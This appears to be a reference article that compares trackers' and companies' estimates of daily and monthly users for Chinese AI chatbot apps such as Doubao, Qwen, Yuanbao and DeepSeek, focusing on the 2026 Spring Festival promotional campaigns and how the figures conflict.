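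Peng reports in *China's AI App Monthly Active Users Hit 100 Million in November* that QuestMobile estimated 56 million users for Doubao that month and about 22 million for Kimi. AICPB's estimate was therefore 7% higher for Doubao and about 42% lower for Kimi. Both ranked Doubao first, but QuestMobile ranked Kimi second and AICPB ranked Wenxiaoyan second. Doubao had almost five times as many users as Kimi by AICPB's figures and two and a half times as many by QuestMobile's.

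The close match for Doubao is mildly reassuring, though both trackers could be wrong. A third tracker, the Chinese research firm iResearch, counted only 48.2 million devices using Doubao in January 2025 (李, 2025, *2025年中国AI类App流量分析报告*). Its count was lower even though it came two months later, when Doubao was growing, and iResearch's database covers computers as well as phones. The three estimates for the market's largest chatbot differ by up to a quarter, even with no holiday campaign to disturb them.

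### DeepSeek's first months

AICPB's estimates for DeepSeek are further from those of other trackers. DeepSeek released its app on 11 January 2025 and became famous worldwide within weeks. Backlinko's *DeepSeek AI Usage Stats* reports AICPB's estimate that DeepSeek had 33.7 million monthly users worldwide that January. VnExpress' *DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT in new monthly visits* gives the same number for February, perhaps because AICPB published the estimate that month.

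Backlinko also gives AICPB's breakdown by country, with 30.71% of the users in China, 13.59% in India and 6.94% in Indonesia. The Chinese share works out to about 10.3 million users, while iResearch counted 18.9 million devices in China.

The gap was still there in March. AICPB put DeepSeek at 96.88 million monthly users worldwide in April, up 25.81% from the month before, which implies about 77 million in March. But iResearch counted more than 100 million devices in China alone in March, as 李 reports. iResearch's count includes computers, which may explain some of the gap, but it is still odd for a worldwide figure to be so far below a national one.

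AICPB's data may have covered too few Chinese Android phones, which would happen if its source relied on Apple's App Store and Google Play. That would also explain why China's share of DeepSeek's users looks so low. But the same gap should have lowered AICPB's figure for Doubao in November 2024, which was slightly above QuestMobile's. AICPB may use different sources for Chinese apps and for apps with users around the world.

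### Where the 22.15 million figure came from

Many websites have repeated that DeepSeek had 22.15 million daily users in January 2025, often without saying who estimated it. TrendForce's *China's DeepSeek Hits 20M Daily Active Users, Reaching 40% of ChatGPT's Base* (2025), published on 7 February, took the number from the Chinese technology site mydrivers and doesn't mention AICPB. The estimate was for a single day, 31 January, and was 41.6% of ChatGPT's 53.23 million.

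Backlinko credits AICPB for the figure of 22.2 million daily DeepSeek users but calls it an average for January. That can't be right, since the app did not exist for the first ten days of the month. It would also mean that two-thirds of the month's 33.7 million users opened the app on an average day, a share that is more believable for the last day of a steep climb. Panto, a software vendor, credits Reuters instead of AICPB, describes the users as "in China", and dates the figure to 11 January, the day the app came out.

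The estimate of 100 million daily users is probably AICPB's. Backlinko also attributes the monthly total and the country shares to AICPB, so it seems to have used AICPB's own data. But of these accounts, only Backlinko's attributes the daily figure to AICPB, and it got the date wrong.

TrendForce also reported that DeepSeek had overtaken Doubao, which had 17 million daily users. The comparison is misleading because DeepSeek's 22.15 million daily users were worldwide, while Doubao's are nearly all in China. If 31% of DeepSeek's daily users were in China, like its monthly users, it had nearly 7 million there, well under half of Doubao's total. DeepSeek may still have been ahead in China, though the 22.15 million figure doesn't show it. According to VnExpress, QuestMobile, whose app figures normally cover only China, put DeepSeek above 30 million daily users by early February.

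The 17 million figure for Doubao, which TrendForce attributes to the news site Tech in Asia, may also come from AICPB. If so, AICPB's estimate of Doubao's daily users rose by only about half in a year, to the roughly 25 million implied for early February 2026. QuestMobile's count of Doubao's monthly users almost tripled in nine months, from 56 million in November 2024 to the 157 million that Chow reports for August 2025. This is another reason to think AICPB's estimate for the period before the 2026 holiday was too low. But a database run by QbitAI, a Chinese technology news outlet, also gave a low figure for Doubao, which Huajin Securities quotes as 27 million daily users in July 2025.

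### The missing method

There is no known public description of how AICPB estimates daily users. If AICPB has explained its method on its own site or on WeChat, the outlets that quote its figures don't pass the explanation on. Moore and Zhao, by contrast, name the suppliers of both their website and their app data. To judge AICPB's claim that Doubao passed 100 million daily users, a reader would need to know at least the following:

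- Does the count cover both iPhones and Android phones? If it includes Android, how does AICPB deal with China's many app stores and with differences between phone brands?
- Does AICPB have its own panel, buy estimates from another firm or collect numbers that companies announce? If it buys from a firm whose data other rankings also use, agreement between them is not independent confirmation.
- Does a person who uses Doubao only in a browser count? If so, does someone who uses both the browser and the app count once or twice?
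- Is a user a device or an account, and does the figure cover China or the whole world?
- How far have AICPB's past estimates been from companies' own counts, and does it correct old figures when it changes its method or supplier?

Estimating DeepSeek's country shares requires data on phones in India, Indonesia, the United States and France as well as China. A Chinese ranking site is unlikely to run panels in all those countries, so AICPB probably bought at least its worldwide app data from a larger firm or copied them from a published source. Its daily figures for Doubao, Yuanbao and Qwen could have come from the same supplier, from a Chinese one or from several.

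## What other trackers measured over the same holiday and after

QuestMobile also estimated daily users over the 2026 holiday. The table compares its figures, mostly from Wallstreetcn's summary of the Morgan Stanley review, with the ones Pan and Goh took from AICPB:

| | AICPB: before | AICPB: peak | QuestMobile: before | QuestMobile: peak | QuestMobile's peak as a multiple of AICPB's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
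| Doubao | about 25 million* (early February) | over 100 million (16 February) | 84 million (10 February) | 144.5 million (16 February) | up to 1.4* |
| Yuanbao | 20 million (early February) | 50 million (16 February) | 7 million (January) | 40.5 million (16 February) | 0.8* |
| Qwen | under 10 million (early February) | 30 million (16 February) | 7 million (just before 6 February) | 73.5 million (7 February) | 2.5* |

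*\* Calculated from the other figures.*

AICPB and QuestMobile both ranked Doubao first by a wide margin, but AICPB ranked Yuanbao second and QuestMobile ranked Qwen second. Their dates for Qwen's peak are nine days apart.

The two peaks for Doubao are consistent, since 144.5 million is also "over 100 million", but the trackers' growth figures differ widely. AICPB's figures show Doubao's daily users roughly quadrupling, the fastest growth of the three apps. QuestMobile's show Doubao growing the slowest, by 72%, while Yuanbao grew almost sixfold and Qwen more than tenfold.

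The trackers are closer on how many users Doubao and Yuanbao gained. Doubao added about 75 million or more according to AICPB and 60.5 million according to QuestMobile. Yuanbao added 30 million according to AICPB and 33.5 million according to QuestMobile. QuestMobile's starting level for Yuanbao is from January, before Tencent's giveaway began, whereas some of the 20 million users in AICPB's starting level may already have come for the money. The trackers differ widely only on Qwen's gain, which was just over 20 million according to AICPB and about 66 million according to QuestMobile.

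Readers therefore got different impressions of Alibaba's campaign depending on which tracker the journalist used. Pan and Goh treated it as a poor return on the money. Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile — and begging for more users* (2026) instead used QuestMobile's figures for Qwen and described record numbers of daily users.

QuestMobile's data also covered Baidu, which does not appear in the AICPB figures that Reuters reported. Baidu offered 500 million yuan, half as much as Tencent, but its Wenxin app peaked at only 826,000 daily users.

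### Doubao's users before the holiday

The largest disagreement about Doubao concerns early February. Reuters' *China's ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 AI model for 'agent era'* (15 February 2026) cites QuestMobile data showing that Qwen's daily users jumped from 7 million to 58 million, "just 23 million shy" of Doubao's on the same day. That puts Doubao at about 81 million.

The article doesn't date the comparison, but it was almost certainly for 6 February, the first day of Alibaba's vouchers, when Qwen had 58.5 million daily users according to Wallstreetcn. Doubao's 81 million that day fits with its 84 million four days later, but both figures come from QuestMobile, so they show only that QuestMobile's series is consistent. Ten days after publishing the 58 million figure for Qwen, Reuters ran Pan and Goh's article, which put Qwen's peak at 30 million and did not mention the earlier figure.

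Wallstreetcn's higher starting figure of 17 million daily users for Qwen is probably a mistake. The same article gives 17 million as Qwen's average *weekly* users before the campaign, and daily and weekly users could only be equal if every weekly user opened the app every day. AICPB's figure of "under 10 million" also supports the 7 million in Reuters.

Weekly user counts offer a check on the two starting levels for Doubao. Every weekly user was active on at least one of the seven days, so the week's daily totals must add up to at least the weekly total. Average daily users must therefore be at least a seventh of weekly users, or about 14%. Reuters reported 155 million weekly users for Doubao, from data QuestMobile published in late December 2025, and Wallstreetcn reported an average of 179 million for the first weeks of 2026.

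| Doubao's daily users in early February | Share of 155 million weekly users | Days of use per week | Share of 179 million weekly users | Days of use per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 million (QuestMobile) | 52% | 3.7 | 45% | 3.2 |
| 25 million (implied by AICPB) | 16% | 1.1 | 14% | 0.98 |

The last figure is impossible, because nobody can be a weekly user on less than one day a week. Reuters states the multiple loosely enough that AICPB's starting level could have been as high as 29 million, which would raise the figure to 1.1 days. But then nearly everyone who used Doubao in a given week would have opened it on only one day. QuestMobile's later data suggest much more frequent use. *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (杨, 2026) reports that Doubao had 181 million daily users on 30 September 2026, or 43% of its users for the whole month.

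A similar calculation casts doubt on AICPB's figures for Qwen. AICPB put Qwen below 10 million daily users from 2 to 5 February, before the vouchers, and at no more than its peak of 30 million from 6 to 8 February. The seven daily totals therefore add up to less than 130 million, but QuestMobile counted 134 million users that week. Rounding could explain the gap only if almost nobody used Qwen on more than one day.

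These tests assume that QuestMobile's weekly figures are roughly right. If QuestMobile greatly overestimated both apps, AICPB's numbers could still be right. But the few company figures suggest that QuestMobile underestimated them. Its peak for Yuanbao is about a fifth below the 50 million that Tencent announced, and its early February figure for Doubao is below the 100 million in the December leak.

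### The App Store chart and a third tracker

Apple's public download charts offer a check on timing that doesn't depend on a panel of users. On 17 February, the day after the Gala, the top free iPhone app in mainland China was Afu, a health assistant from Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group. Yuanbao, Doubao and Qwen followed in that order, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance’s Doubao Dominates Spring Festival Gala With 1.9 Billion AI Interactions* (2026). The ranking needs some caution because it comes from a summary box that Caixin labels as AI-generated, and the same box dates the Gala's busiest minute to 9 February, a week early.

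Neither tracker puts Yuanbao ahead of Doubao, but the chart reflects new downloads rather than total use, and an app that tens of millions of people already use every day has fewer new users left to gain. A high rank is also little evidence of total use. Diandian Data's *Seedance 2.0 boosted the rapid growth of tofu buns after the festival* (2026) reports that Afu, which ranked high, had about 4.4 million App Store downloads over the whole festival period. Diandian is another Chinese tracker, and "tofu buns" is a machine translation of Doubao, whose name means "bean bun".

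According to Diandian's review, Yuanbao led the chart for five days from 1 February, and Qwen led from the 6th until the 13th. Between 13 and 17 February, Afu's daily downloads were at times higher than those of all three chatbots, which supports Caixin's ranking of Afu first. Doubao took the lead after that.

This sequence fits QuestMobile's date for Qwen's peak better than AICPB's. Qwen led the chart the same week it received most of its orders, and the rush was over by New Year's Eve. But daily use can keep rising after downloads slow if new users keep coming back, so the chart doesn't rule out a peak on the 16th.

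Diandian agrees with AICPB on Doubao, saying that the app reached 100 million daily users in China on New Year's Eve. Diandian's own estimate was probably close to that number, since it would hardly have described a measurement of 144.5 million that way. This gives some support to AICPB's peak, but Diandian published on 5 March, eight days after AICPB, and could have used the same underlying data.

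### Why the trackers might disagree

AICPB's method isn't known, so any explanation of why its figures differ from QuestMobile's is a hypothesis. AICPB's figures are far lower for Doubao's starting level and Qwen's peak but higher for Yuanbao's peak, so a good explanation has to account for differences in both directions.

AICPB may have counted only some phones, though missing a fixed share of them would not explain its figures. Diandian notes that Doubao's lead is most obvious when Android is included, so data drawn mostly from iPhones would make Doubao look small beside its rivals, which fits AICPB's low starting level. But if AICPB had missed a fixed share of phones, its figures should be about the same fraction of QuestMobile's throughout. For Doubao, they rise from 30% of QuestMobile's before the holiday to at least 69% at the peak, and AICPB's peak figure for Yuanbao is 123% of QuestMobile's,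 which missing phones can't explain.

A stricter definition of "active" would also lower the numbers. If AICPB required people to type something, it would leave out those who opened Qwen, looked at the offer and left. There may have been many of them, because QuestMobile counted only 19.7 million of Qwen's 73.5 million users on 7 February as participants in the promotion. Nearly 54 million others opened the app without taking part, although it normally had 7 million users a day. But this hypothesis explains Doubao's figure poorly. Doubao's average user spent about ten minutes a day in the app before the holiday, so excluding people who typed nothing shouldn't remove two-thirds of its users.

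AICPB may have relied on a panel that missed the people who came for vouchers, but that alone would not explain its figure for Qwen. If the panel had missed all 19.7 million of QuestMobile's participants, Qwen would still have had about 54 million users, well above 30 million. A panel made up mainly of city dwellers could have missed a much wider group, since nearly half of Qwen's orders came from users in counties and rural areas, according to Alibaba's figures. But such a panel should also have missed much of the Gala's audience, and AICPB's figure for Doubao is closest to QuestMobile's on the night of the Gala.

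QuestMobile's count of participants fits Alibaba's order total fairly well. QuestMobile counted 14.8 million participants on 6 February and 19.7 million on the 7th, while Qwen took an average of about 17 million orders a day that week. Participants and buyers aren't necessarily the same people, and some placed several orders, but this is still the best evidence that QuestMobile got the scale of Qwen's campaign about right.

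Reporting errors could explain some of the discrepancies. All three of AICPB's peaks fall on 16 February. If AICPB had compared the three apps on that day, New Year's Eve, and someone later called each number a peak, then Qwen could have had 73.5 million users on the 7th and 30 million on the 16th. "About four times" may also have described Doubao's downloads rather than its daily users. Four times QuestMobile's 81 million would be 324 million, more than the 253 million people it counted using Doubao in the entire week of the Gala. In that case, the growth figure would be wrong, but "over 100 million" could still be right.

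Small errors of this kind are common. Wallstreetcn's 17 million is one example. Another is QuestMobile's figure for how many times the average DeepSeek user opened the app in September, which is 65.9 in 金融界 and 64.9 in 杨's article. But Pan and Goh describe Yuanbao's growth as steady up to its peak, which suggests that they or AICPB had figures for several days.

AICPB may also have combined figures from several sources. If it took Yuanbao's 50 million from Tencent's announcement, that would explain the one case where its figure is higher than QuestMobile's. Tencent's count may include people who used Yuanbao inside WeChat, whereas QuestMobile counted users of the app. Mixed sources would also explain why AICPB's 203 million monthly users for Qwen fit QuestMobile's 165 million weekly users at the height of the campaign better than AICPB's own daily figures.

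This last hypothesis, perhaps combined with thin coverage of Android, fits the most facts. But a mixture of sources could produce almost any set of numbers, so the fit is only weak evidence for it.

### Monthly users through 2026

Estimates for the rest of the year show how much trackers differ when no holiday campaign is affecting the figures. QuestMobile's monthly figures for March come from 新浪网's *豆包月活3.45亿一家独大！稳居AI应用榜首* (2026), those for mid-year from 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026), and those for September from 杨.

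The Chinese data firm Xsignal publishes a second series. The newspaper 新京报 (Beijing News) reports Xsignal's combined app and web totals for June in 杜 and 罗 (2026), *AI App半年考*, for July in 杜 and 罗 (2026), *AI App月报*, and for August in 杜, 罗 and 任 (2026), *AI应用月报*. Xsignal's own half-year review, *上半年，全球AI应用行业有哪些看点？* (2026), counts only the apps.

| Monthly users, millions | Doubao | Qwen | DeepSeek | Yuanbao |
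|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestMobile, app, March | 345 | 166 | 127 | not given |
| QuestMobile, app, June | 382 | 167 | 130 | not given |
| QuestMobile, app, September | 419 | 158 | 123 | not given |
| Xsignal, app, June | 468 | 180 | not given | not given |
| Xsignal, app and web, June | 528 | 207* | 165 | 79 |
| Xsignal, app and web, July | 529 | 177 | 139 | 74* |
| Xsignal, app and web, August | 553 | 175 | 142* | 68 |

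*\* Calculated from the growth rates in the articles.*

QuestMobile's figure of 382 million for Doubao is more likely from June than from May, the month TechNode (2026) gives. *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告* (杨, 2026) has the same total for AI-native apps as TechNode, 499 million, and the same growth rate, but for June. TechNode also reports that Doubao added 13.78 million users between May and June, so QuestMobile already had June's data. If 382 million is the June figure, Doubao had about 368 million users in May.

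Xsignal's estimate for the Doubao app alone in June is 86 million, or 23%, higher than QuestMobile's. Its estimate for Qwen is only 8% higher. Two established firms differ by almost a quarter on China's most popular chatbot in an ordinary month, so a similar error in a daily estimate wouldn't be surprising.

The gap grows when Xsignal adds web users, which puts its June total for Doubao 38% above QuestMobile's. Including those users accounts for 60 million of the difference, which is a difference in scope, not in accuracy.

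Trackers' estimates for new products can differ several-fold. Xsignal estimated that Alibaba's office assistant, Qwen Office, had 1.2 million monthly users in August, while QuestMobile estimated 7.9 million in September. For Tencent's WorkBuddy, the figures were 11.4 million and 32.4 million. Growth explains part of the difference, since Qwen Office roughly quadrupled in August alone. QuestMobile also adds up use across more than one platform. These gaps make the 2.5-fold disagreement over Qwen less surprising, because Qwen was also growing extremely fast when the trackers measured its peak.

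Even second place depends on the tracker's categories. In July and August, Xsignal ranked Alibaba's Quark second and Qwen third, while QuestMobile's list of AI-native apps has Qwen second and DeepSeek third. Xsignal also lists a much smaller product under the English name "Qwen", separate from the Chinese chatbot 千问 that this reference calls Qwen. The smaller product fell from 10.3 million monthly users in June to 8.7 million in July. An English reader could easily misread the July article's headline, that "Qwen" dropped out of the group of apps with over 10 million users, as referring to the chatbot, which has 177 million.

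### What was left of the holiday gains

According to Xsignal, Qwen went from 72 million monthly users in January to 322 million in February, then fell to between 170 and 190 million. It passed 200 million again in June and was back at 175 million in August. That was still about 103 million more than in January, or 41% of the 250 million gained in February.

QuestMobile's daily figures give a somewhat lower share. Qwen had 7 million daily users before the campaign, 73.5 million at the peak and 29 million on 30 September, so it kept about a third of its gain and still had four times as many daily users as before the campaign. The 29 million were 18% of its monthly users for September, which works out to five or six days of use a month for the average user, compared with about thirteen for Doubao.

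Like AICPB's figures, these totals don't show whether the same people stayed. Michigan Public interviewed a 19-year-old delivery driver, Li Hao, who tried Qwen for the free milk tea, never opened it again and went back to Doubao. Xsignal's February total of 322 million would include him, and someone who discovered Qwen in the summer could have replaced him in the count by August.

AICPB's warning in February about Doubao's and Yuanbao's new users was right for Yuanbao. Xsignal estimated that Yuanbao's monthly users in June were nearly 40% below their February high, and by August they had fallen by about half.

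The warning about Doubao now looks wrong. Doubao's daily use fell after the Gala, but QuestMobile put it at 181 million users on 30 September, 25% above the holiday peak. Doubao had gained about 100 million daily users since early February and Qwen 22 million, although Qwen had grown faster in percentage terms.

Diandian attributes much of Doubao's growth after the holiday to Seedance 2.0, a video-generation model that ByteDance released four days before the Gala. Doubao's users have become slightly less active as their number has grown. Between June and September, the average user opened the app 6.1% less often and spent 7.8% less time in it, according to the QuestMobile figures in 金融界.

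## What the companies disclosed and what leaked

On 24 December 2025, nearly eight weeks before the Gala, the technology news outlet 36Kr reported that Doubao had more than 100 million daily active users. If 36Kr was right, Doubao did not first pass 100 million on 16 February, though it may still have been above that level that day, as AICPB reported.

### The December report

36Kr got the figure from people inside ByteDance, not from a company announcement. According to KrASIA's *Doubao hits 100 million DAUs as ByteDance extends its AI lead*, an English adaptation of the 36Kr story, multiple sources confirmed the milestone. The adaptation doesn't mention any internal document, quote a ByteDance spokesperson, give the date Doubao passed 100 million, or define a daily user.

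Because several sources gave the same number, it is less likely that one person invented or misremembered it. But they may all have seen the same internal dashboard, in which case they did not check the count independently.

The English adaptation makes the story sound more certain than it was. Its first sentence states that Doubao's daily users have "officially" exceeded 100 million, but the article contains no official statement. TechNode was more careful and attributed the claim to "people familiar with ByteDance's internal data".

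The insiders may have wanted to make ByteDance look good. One told 36Kr that Doubao had cost less to promote than any other ByteDance product with 100 million daily users. The comparison was flattering because Alibaba was promoting Qwen heavily and Tencent had spent billions of yuan advertising Yuanbao. But others at ByteDance warned that Doubao had no clear way to make money and was expensive to run for so many people. ByteDance would probably have left those warnings out of a story it had planted.

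The figure is high but plausible compared with QuestMobile's estimates. QuestMobile put Doubao at 155 million weekly users in December, so 100 million daily users would mean the average weekly user opened it 4.5 days a week. QuestMobile's own daily estimate for early February works out to 3.7 days a week.

If AICPB's starting level of about 25 million is also right, Doubao lost three-quarters of its daily users in six weeks and regained them all in the next two. QuestMobile's weekly figures, however, rose over the same winter. AICPB probably knew about the December report, since 36Kr publishes AICPB's website ranking.

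### Could both counts be right?

ByteDance's figure may cover more than the phone app. The 26 million monthly users that ByteDance announced in May 2024 included people on PCs, but Pan and Goh refer to "the Doubao app". Doubao could therefore have passed 100 million daily users across all devices in December and on phones alone in February.

This explanation fits QuestMobile's data fairly well. In June 2026, adding web users raised Xsignal's monthly estimate for Doubao by 13%. If web users add the same share to the daily count, QuestMobile's figure of 84 million app users on 10 February rises to about 95 million across app and web. That is close to the leaked figure, and QuestMobile may undercount slightly, as it seems to have done for Yuanbao.

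The figure of 100 million doesn't fit AICPB's starting level of 25 million daily app users. Another 75 million people a day would have had to use Doubao only outside the app, or three for every app user. ByteDance could reach that total by counting people who use Doubao's functions inside its other apps, such as Douyin. But KrASIA presents the milestone as one for the Doubao app and compares it with ByteDance's other products.

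The December figure may also have come from a single day of unusually high use. Doubao's photo tools were going viral at the time and, according to KrASIA, drove millions of downloads a day. Daily use could have passed 100 million, dropped to 80 or 90 million in January and passed 100 million again on the night of the Gala. That would fit QuestMobile's figures too, but it would not explain a drop to 25 million.

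### What ByteDance and Alibaba counted over the holiday

ByteDance published several numbers about the night of the Gala, but not the number of daily active users. Its 1.9 billion "interactions" covered everything from tapping a prompt to generating a response, according to Dao Insights' *ByteDance turns Spring Festival Gala into AI showcase with Doubao surge*. Caixin Global reports that people made more than 50 million themed avatars and sent 100 million greetings. If each of these was one interaction, together they made up about 8% of the total, and much of the rest may have been taps and prize draws. Someone who sent greetings to ten relatives would also be counted ten times in the 100 million.

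ByteDance's models processed 63.3 billion tokens in their busiest minute. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. This figure also can't be converted into a number of Doubao users without knowing the average number of tokens per request. It would represent about 63 million requests at 1,000 tokens each, or about 13 million at 5,000.

On 17 February, Alibaba announced that more than 130 million people had tried shopping with Qwen's AI for the first time, according to KrASIA's *Qwen sees 130 million AI shoppers*. That total counts each person once over the whole campaign, whereas a daily active user (DAU) figure counts the people who used an app on a single day.

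The campaign began on 6 February, so the total covers about 11 days. An average of 12 million new participants a day is enough to reach 130 million, and both trackers' peaks for Qwen are well above that. The table shows how many user-days each peak allows, where a user-day is one person using Qwen on one day:

| Qwen's daily peak | Most user-days possible in 11 days | Most days of use per participant, on average |
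|---|---|---|
| 30 million (AICPB) | 330 million | 2.5 |
| 73.5 million (QuestMobile) | 809 million | 6.2 |

Qwen's users placed nearly 200 million orders over the holiday, and the Hangzhou government estimates that about one in ten people in China, or roughly 140 million, tried the service. That is an average of about 1.4 orders each, so most participants evidently ordered only once or twice and needn't have used the service on many days. Alibaba's total is therefore compatible with either tracker's peak.

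Alibaba's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026), published on 19 March, reports about 140 million first-time AI shoppers by the end of February. That is only about 10 million more than in mid-February, or less than 1 million a day. Both totals are rounded, but new shoppers had clearly become scarce after the peak. Few of the 22 million people that AICPB counted on 21 February can have been shopping through Qwen for the first time, which gives some support to AICPB's claim that Qwen was keeping its users.

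Alibaba also reported that Qwen had more than 300 million monthly users in February "across all platforms". This is close to Xsignal's 322 million but about 50% more than the 203 million in AICPB's early March app ranking. Web users explain only part of the gap, since they added about 15% to Xsignal's estimate for Qwen in June. Either Alibaba also counted people who used Qwen elsewhere, perhaps inside its shopping apps, or AICPB's figure was too low. Alibaba gave no daily figure in the announcement's section on the Qwen app.

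The number of people who ordered is also easy to confuse with the number of orders. Deep News' *Alibaba's AI Assistant Qwen Processes Over 130 Million Orders During Spring Festival*, which describes a note from the investment bank Jefferies, reports Alibaba's 130 million people as 130 million orders. The error is fairly small because the average participant placed so few orders.

Some of Alibaba's other figures were growth rates with no starting number. For example, KrASIA reports that purchases of cinema tickets rose 372-fold. Daily sales through Qwen could have risen from 100 tickets to 37,200, or from 10,000 to 3.7 million.

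### Tencent's daily figure

According to Longport, Tencent announced on the social network Weibo on 18 February that Yuanbao had passed 50 million daily users and had 114 million monthly users. Of the three companies, only Tencent is known to have given an official daily figure for its chatbot over the holiday.

The day before, Tencent had published much larger numbers about its lottery. Deep News' *Tencent Reveals Data on 1 Billion Yuan Cash Red Packet Campaign* reports more than 3.6 billion draws since 1 February and more than 1 billion tasks completed with Yuanbao's AI. These figures count actions rather than people, and average about 32 draws and nine tasks for each of the 114 million monthly users. The tasks are also a poor measure of interest in the chatbot because people could earn draws by completing them.

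Tencent can count Yuanbao's users exactly, but it decides what to count and when to publish the result. A single day above 50 million daily users was enough for Tencent to say Yuanbao had passed that mark. Tencent didn't name the day, at least in the reports of its announcement, or say whether the total included people who used Yuanbao inside WeChat. It also chose to publish the figure when use was at or near its highest.

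A month later, the table of user numbers in Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) covered WeChat and the older messaging service QQ, but not Yuanbao. GMT8 Press' *Tencent's research and development investment reached a record high* (2026), a summary of the same results, puts Yuanbao's monthly users at more than 100 million but gives no daily figure.

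Tencent uses a stricter measure for its games. A mobile game counts as "evergreen" only if it averages more than 5 million daily users over a quarter and earns enough money. A quarterly average for Yuanbao would have shown how many people kept using it after the cash ran out.

Each company published numbers that suited its own campaign. Alibaba reported the orders it had paid for, and ByteDance reported what the television audience it had paid for did. We can infer little from the lack of a DAU for Qwen or Doubao, because a company may withhold a good number to keep it from rivals as well as withhold a bad one.

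### Reports of 200 million daily users

By June 2026 the leaked figure had doubled to more than 200 million daily users of the Doubao app, according to a report by the Chinese business news outlet LatePost cited in 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026). LatePost also reported that the app earned less than 1 million yuan a day, or less than 0.005 yuan per user, mostly from commissions on online sales. ByteDance had little reason to want this revenue figure published.

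TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026) repeated the figure on 23 September while reporting that ByteDance planned to halve a team of about 50 people who worked on Doubao's chat function. That news also came from LatePost, so the two reports may rest on a single source. Neither explains who counted the users or how.

QuestMobile's data are again fairly close to LatePost's figure. QuestMobile's total for 30 September is 181 million daily app users, or about 204 million with 13% added for the web. LatePost's figure was three months older. If daily use grew as fast as QuestMobile's monthly figures over those months, the equivalent total for June is about 186 million. LatePost's figure is at least 7% higher, a small difference for a comparison this rough.

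On the day 凤凰网科技 published its article, Tan Dai, who runs ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, announced that the Doubao models were processing 180 trillion tokens a day, more than ten times as many as a year earlier. According to TechNode, they were processing more than 50 trillion a day in December. Token use grew up to 3.6-fold in those six months, while the leaked user numbers only doubled. Token use is a poor guide to how many people open the app, because other businesses also pay to use the models and one person who makes videos can use far more computing power than another who asks short questions.

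### The official figure for Doubao Work

As of early December 2026, ByteDance appears never to have published a daily user figure for the main Doubao app. It did announce on 18 November that Doubao Work, a separate AI product for office tasks, had passed 8 million daily users (吕, 2026, *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元*).

Doubao Work was less than three months old. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* (2026) reports that it launched on 25 August as a standalone product closely linked to Lark, ByteDance's workplace messaging and document software. Its 8 million daily users would be at most 4% of LatePost's total for the main app, and many people presumably use both.

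According to 凤凰网科技's *豆包工作上线三个月战报* (2026), ByteDance put the number on a promotional poster, next to a claim of more than 2 billion yuan in annual recurring revenue from businesses. The article doesn't define a daily user, so it's unclear whether the number includes people who encounter Doubao Work's functions while using Lark.

The timing may have been deliberate, since Tencent published its quarterly results the same day and reported more than 10 million daily users for its rival product, WorkBuddy. Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* (2026) reported the two figures together, which is good publicity for the newer product even though it came second.

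ByteDance therefore publishes daily user figures when it chooses. Unlike Alibaba and Tencent, it isn't publicly traded, so it doesn't have to publish quarterly results, where investors might press for a figure for the main app. The leaks are the closest substitute for an official figure, but outsiders can only check whether they are plausible, as with the trackers' estimates above.

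## Who relies on these estimates and for what

ByteDance publishes no daily user figure for the main Doubao app, so anyone comparing it with its rivals needs a tracker's estimate or a leak. News agencies, banks and city governments relied on trackers in 2026, though not always on the same one.

### News agencies

On 14 February, Reuters' *China's ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 AI chatbot* (2026) described Doubao as China's most widely used AI app, based on QuestMobile's count of weekly users from December. A longer Reuters version the next day ranked DeepSeek second, with 81.6 million weekly users. On 25 February, Pan and Goh's article, also published as *ByteDance's Doubao Won China's Holiday AI Chatbot Battle with 100 Million DAU* (2026), used AICPB's daily figures to name Doubao the winner of the holiday contest among AI chatbots.

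Reuters named its source each time, and Doubao led according to both trackers. But readers of the coverage could no longer tell what had changed from one story to the next. Anyone who combined the stories would conclude that Qwen had "peaked" well below its level of ten days before, and that Doubao's daily users had risen by at least 23%, whereas Pan and Goh reported that they had roughly quadrupled.

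The set of apps also changed. Pan and Goh put Doubao ahead of Yuanbao and Qwen but didn't include DeepSeek in the comparison. They could have shown readers that the estimates conflicted by adding one sentence about QuestMobile's earlier figure for Qwen.

Nikkei Asia used a third source, MoonFox, Aurora Mobile's data business. MoonFox also ranked Doubao first and, like AICPB, put Yuanbao second. It found that Qwen's traffic fell relatively little after the holiday. This gives AICPB some support, but Nikkei Asia doesn't report MoonFox's user totals, and AICPB could be one of MoonFox's customers. Nikkei Asia also describes Yuanbao as "closely behind" Doubao, whereas AICPB's figures show Doubao with about twice as many users.

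Reporters also ask trackers to interpret the market. The South China Morning Post quoted AICPB's founder, and an AFP story carried by SpaceDaily quotes a QuestMobile analyst on ByteDance's chances abroad. Trackers can know things that few other outsiders do, including some that daily user totals can't show. QuestMobile estimated, for example, that almost 40% of the people who left DeepSeek's app in May 2025 switched to Doubao.

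### Banks and other analysts

User numbers matter to investors partly because Chinese chatbots have earned little money. Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, told AFP that companies were focusing on gaining users because people weren't yet used to paying, The News reported.

Analysts use different trackers. Morgan Stanley used QuestMobile's data to judge the holiday subsidies, while Huajin Securities credited AICPB for its list of leading apps. The consultancy Sinolytics cites QuestMobile in reporting that Doubao had about twice as many monthly users as the next app in March 2026. By AICPB's figures for May, Doubao had only 1.4 times as many as Qwen. Doubao leads either way, but the size of its lead might matter to an investor in Alibaba.

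The choice of tracker matters less for some questions, such as how much Doubao could earn from subscriptions. Morgan Stanley estimated between $101 million and $1.5 billion a year, according to an article of 25 July on 凤凰网科技. It assumed 345 to 525 million monthly users, of whom between 0.3% and 3% would pay. Both ends of the range imply just under $100 a year per paying user, about the price of the cheapest annual plan. The upper estimate is about fifteen times the lower one, mostly because the assumed share of users who pay varies tenfold, while the number of users varies by a factor of only 1.5. An error of a quarter in the user count would therefore matter much less than the uncertainty about what share of users will pay.

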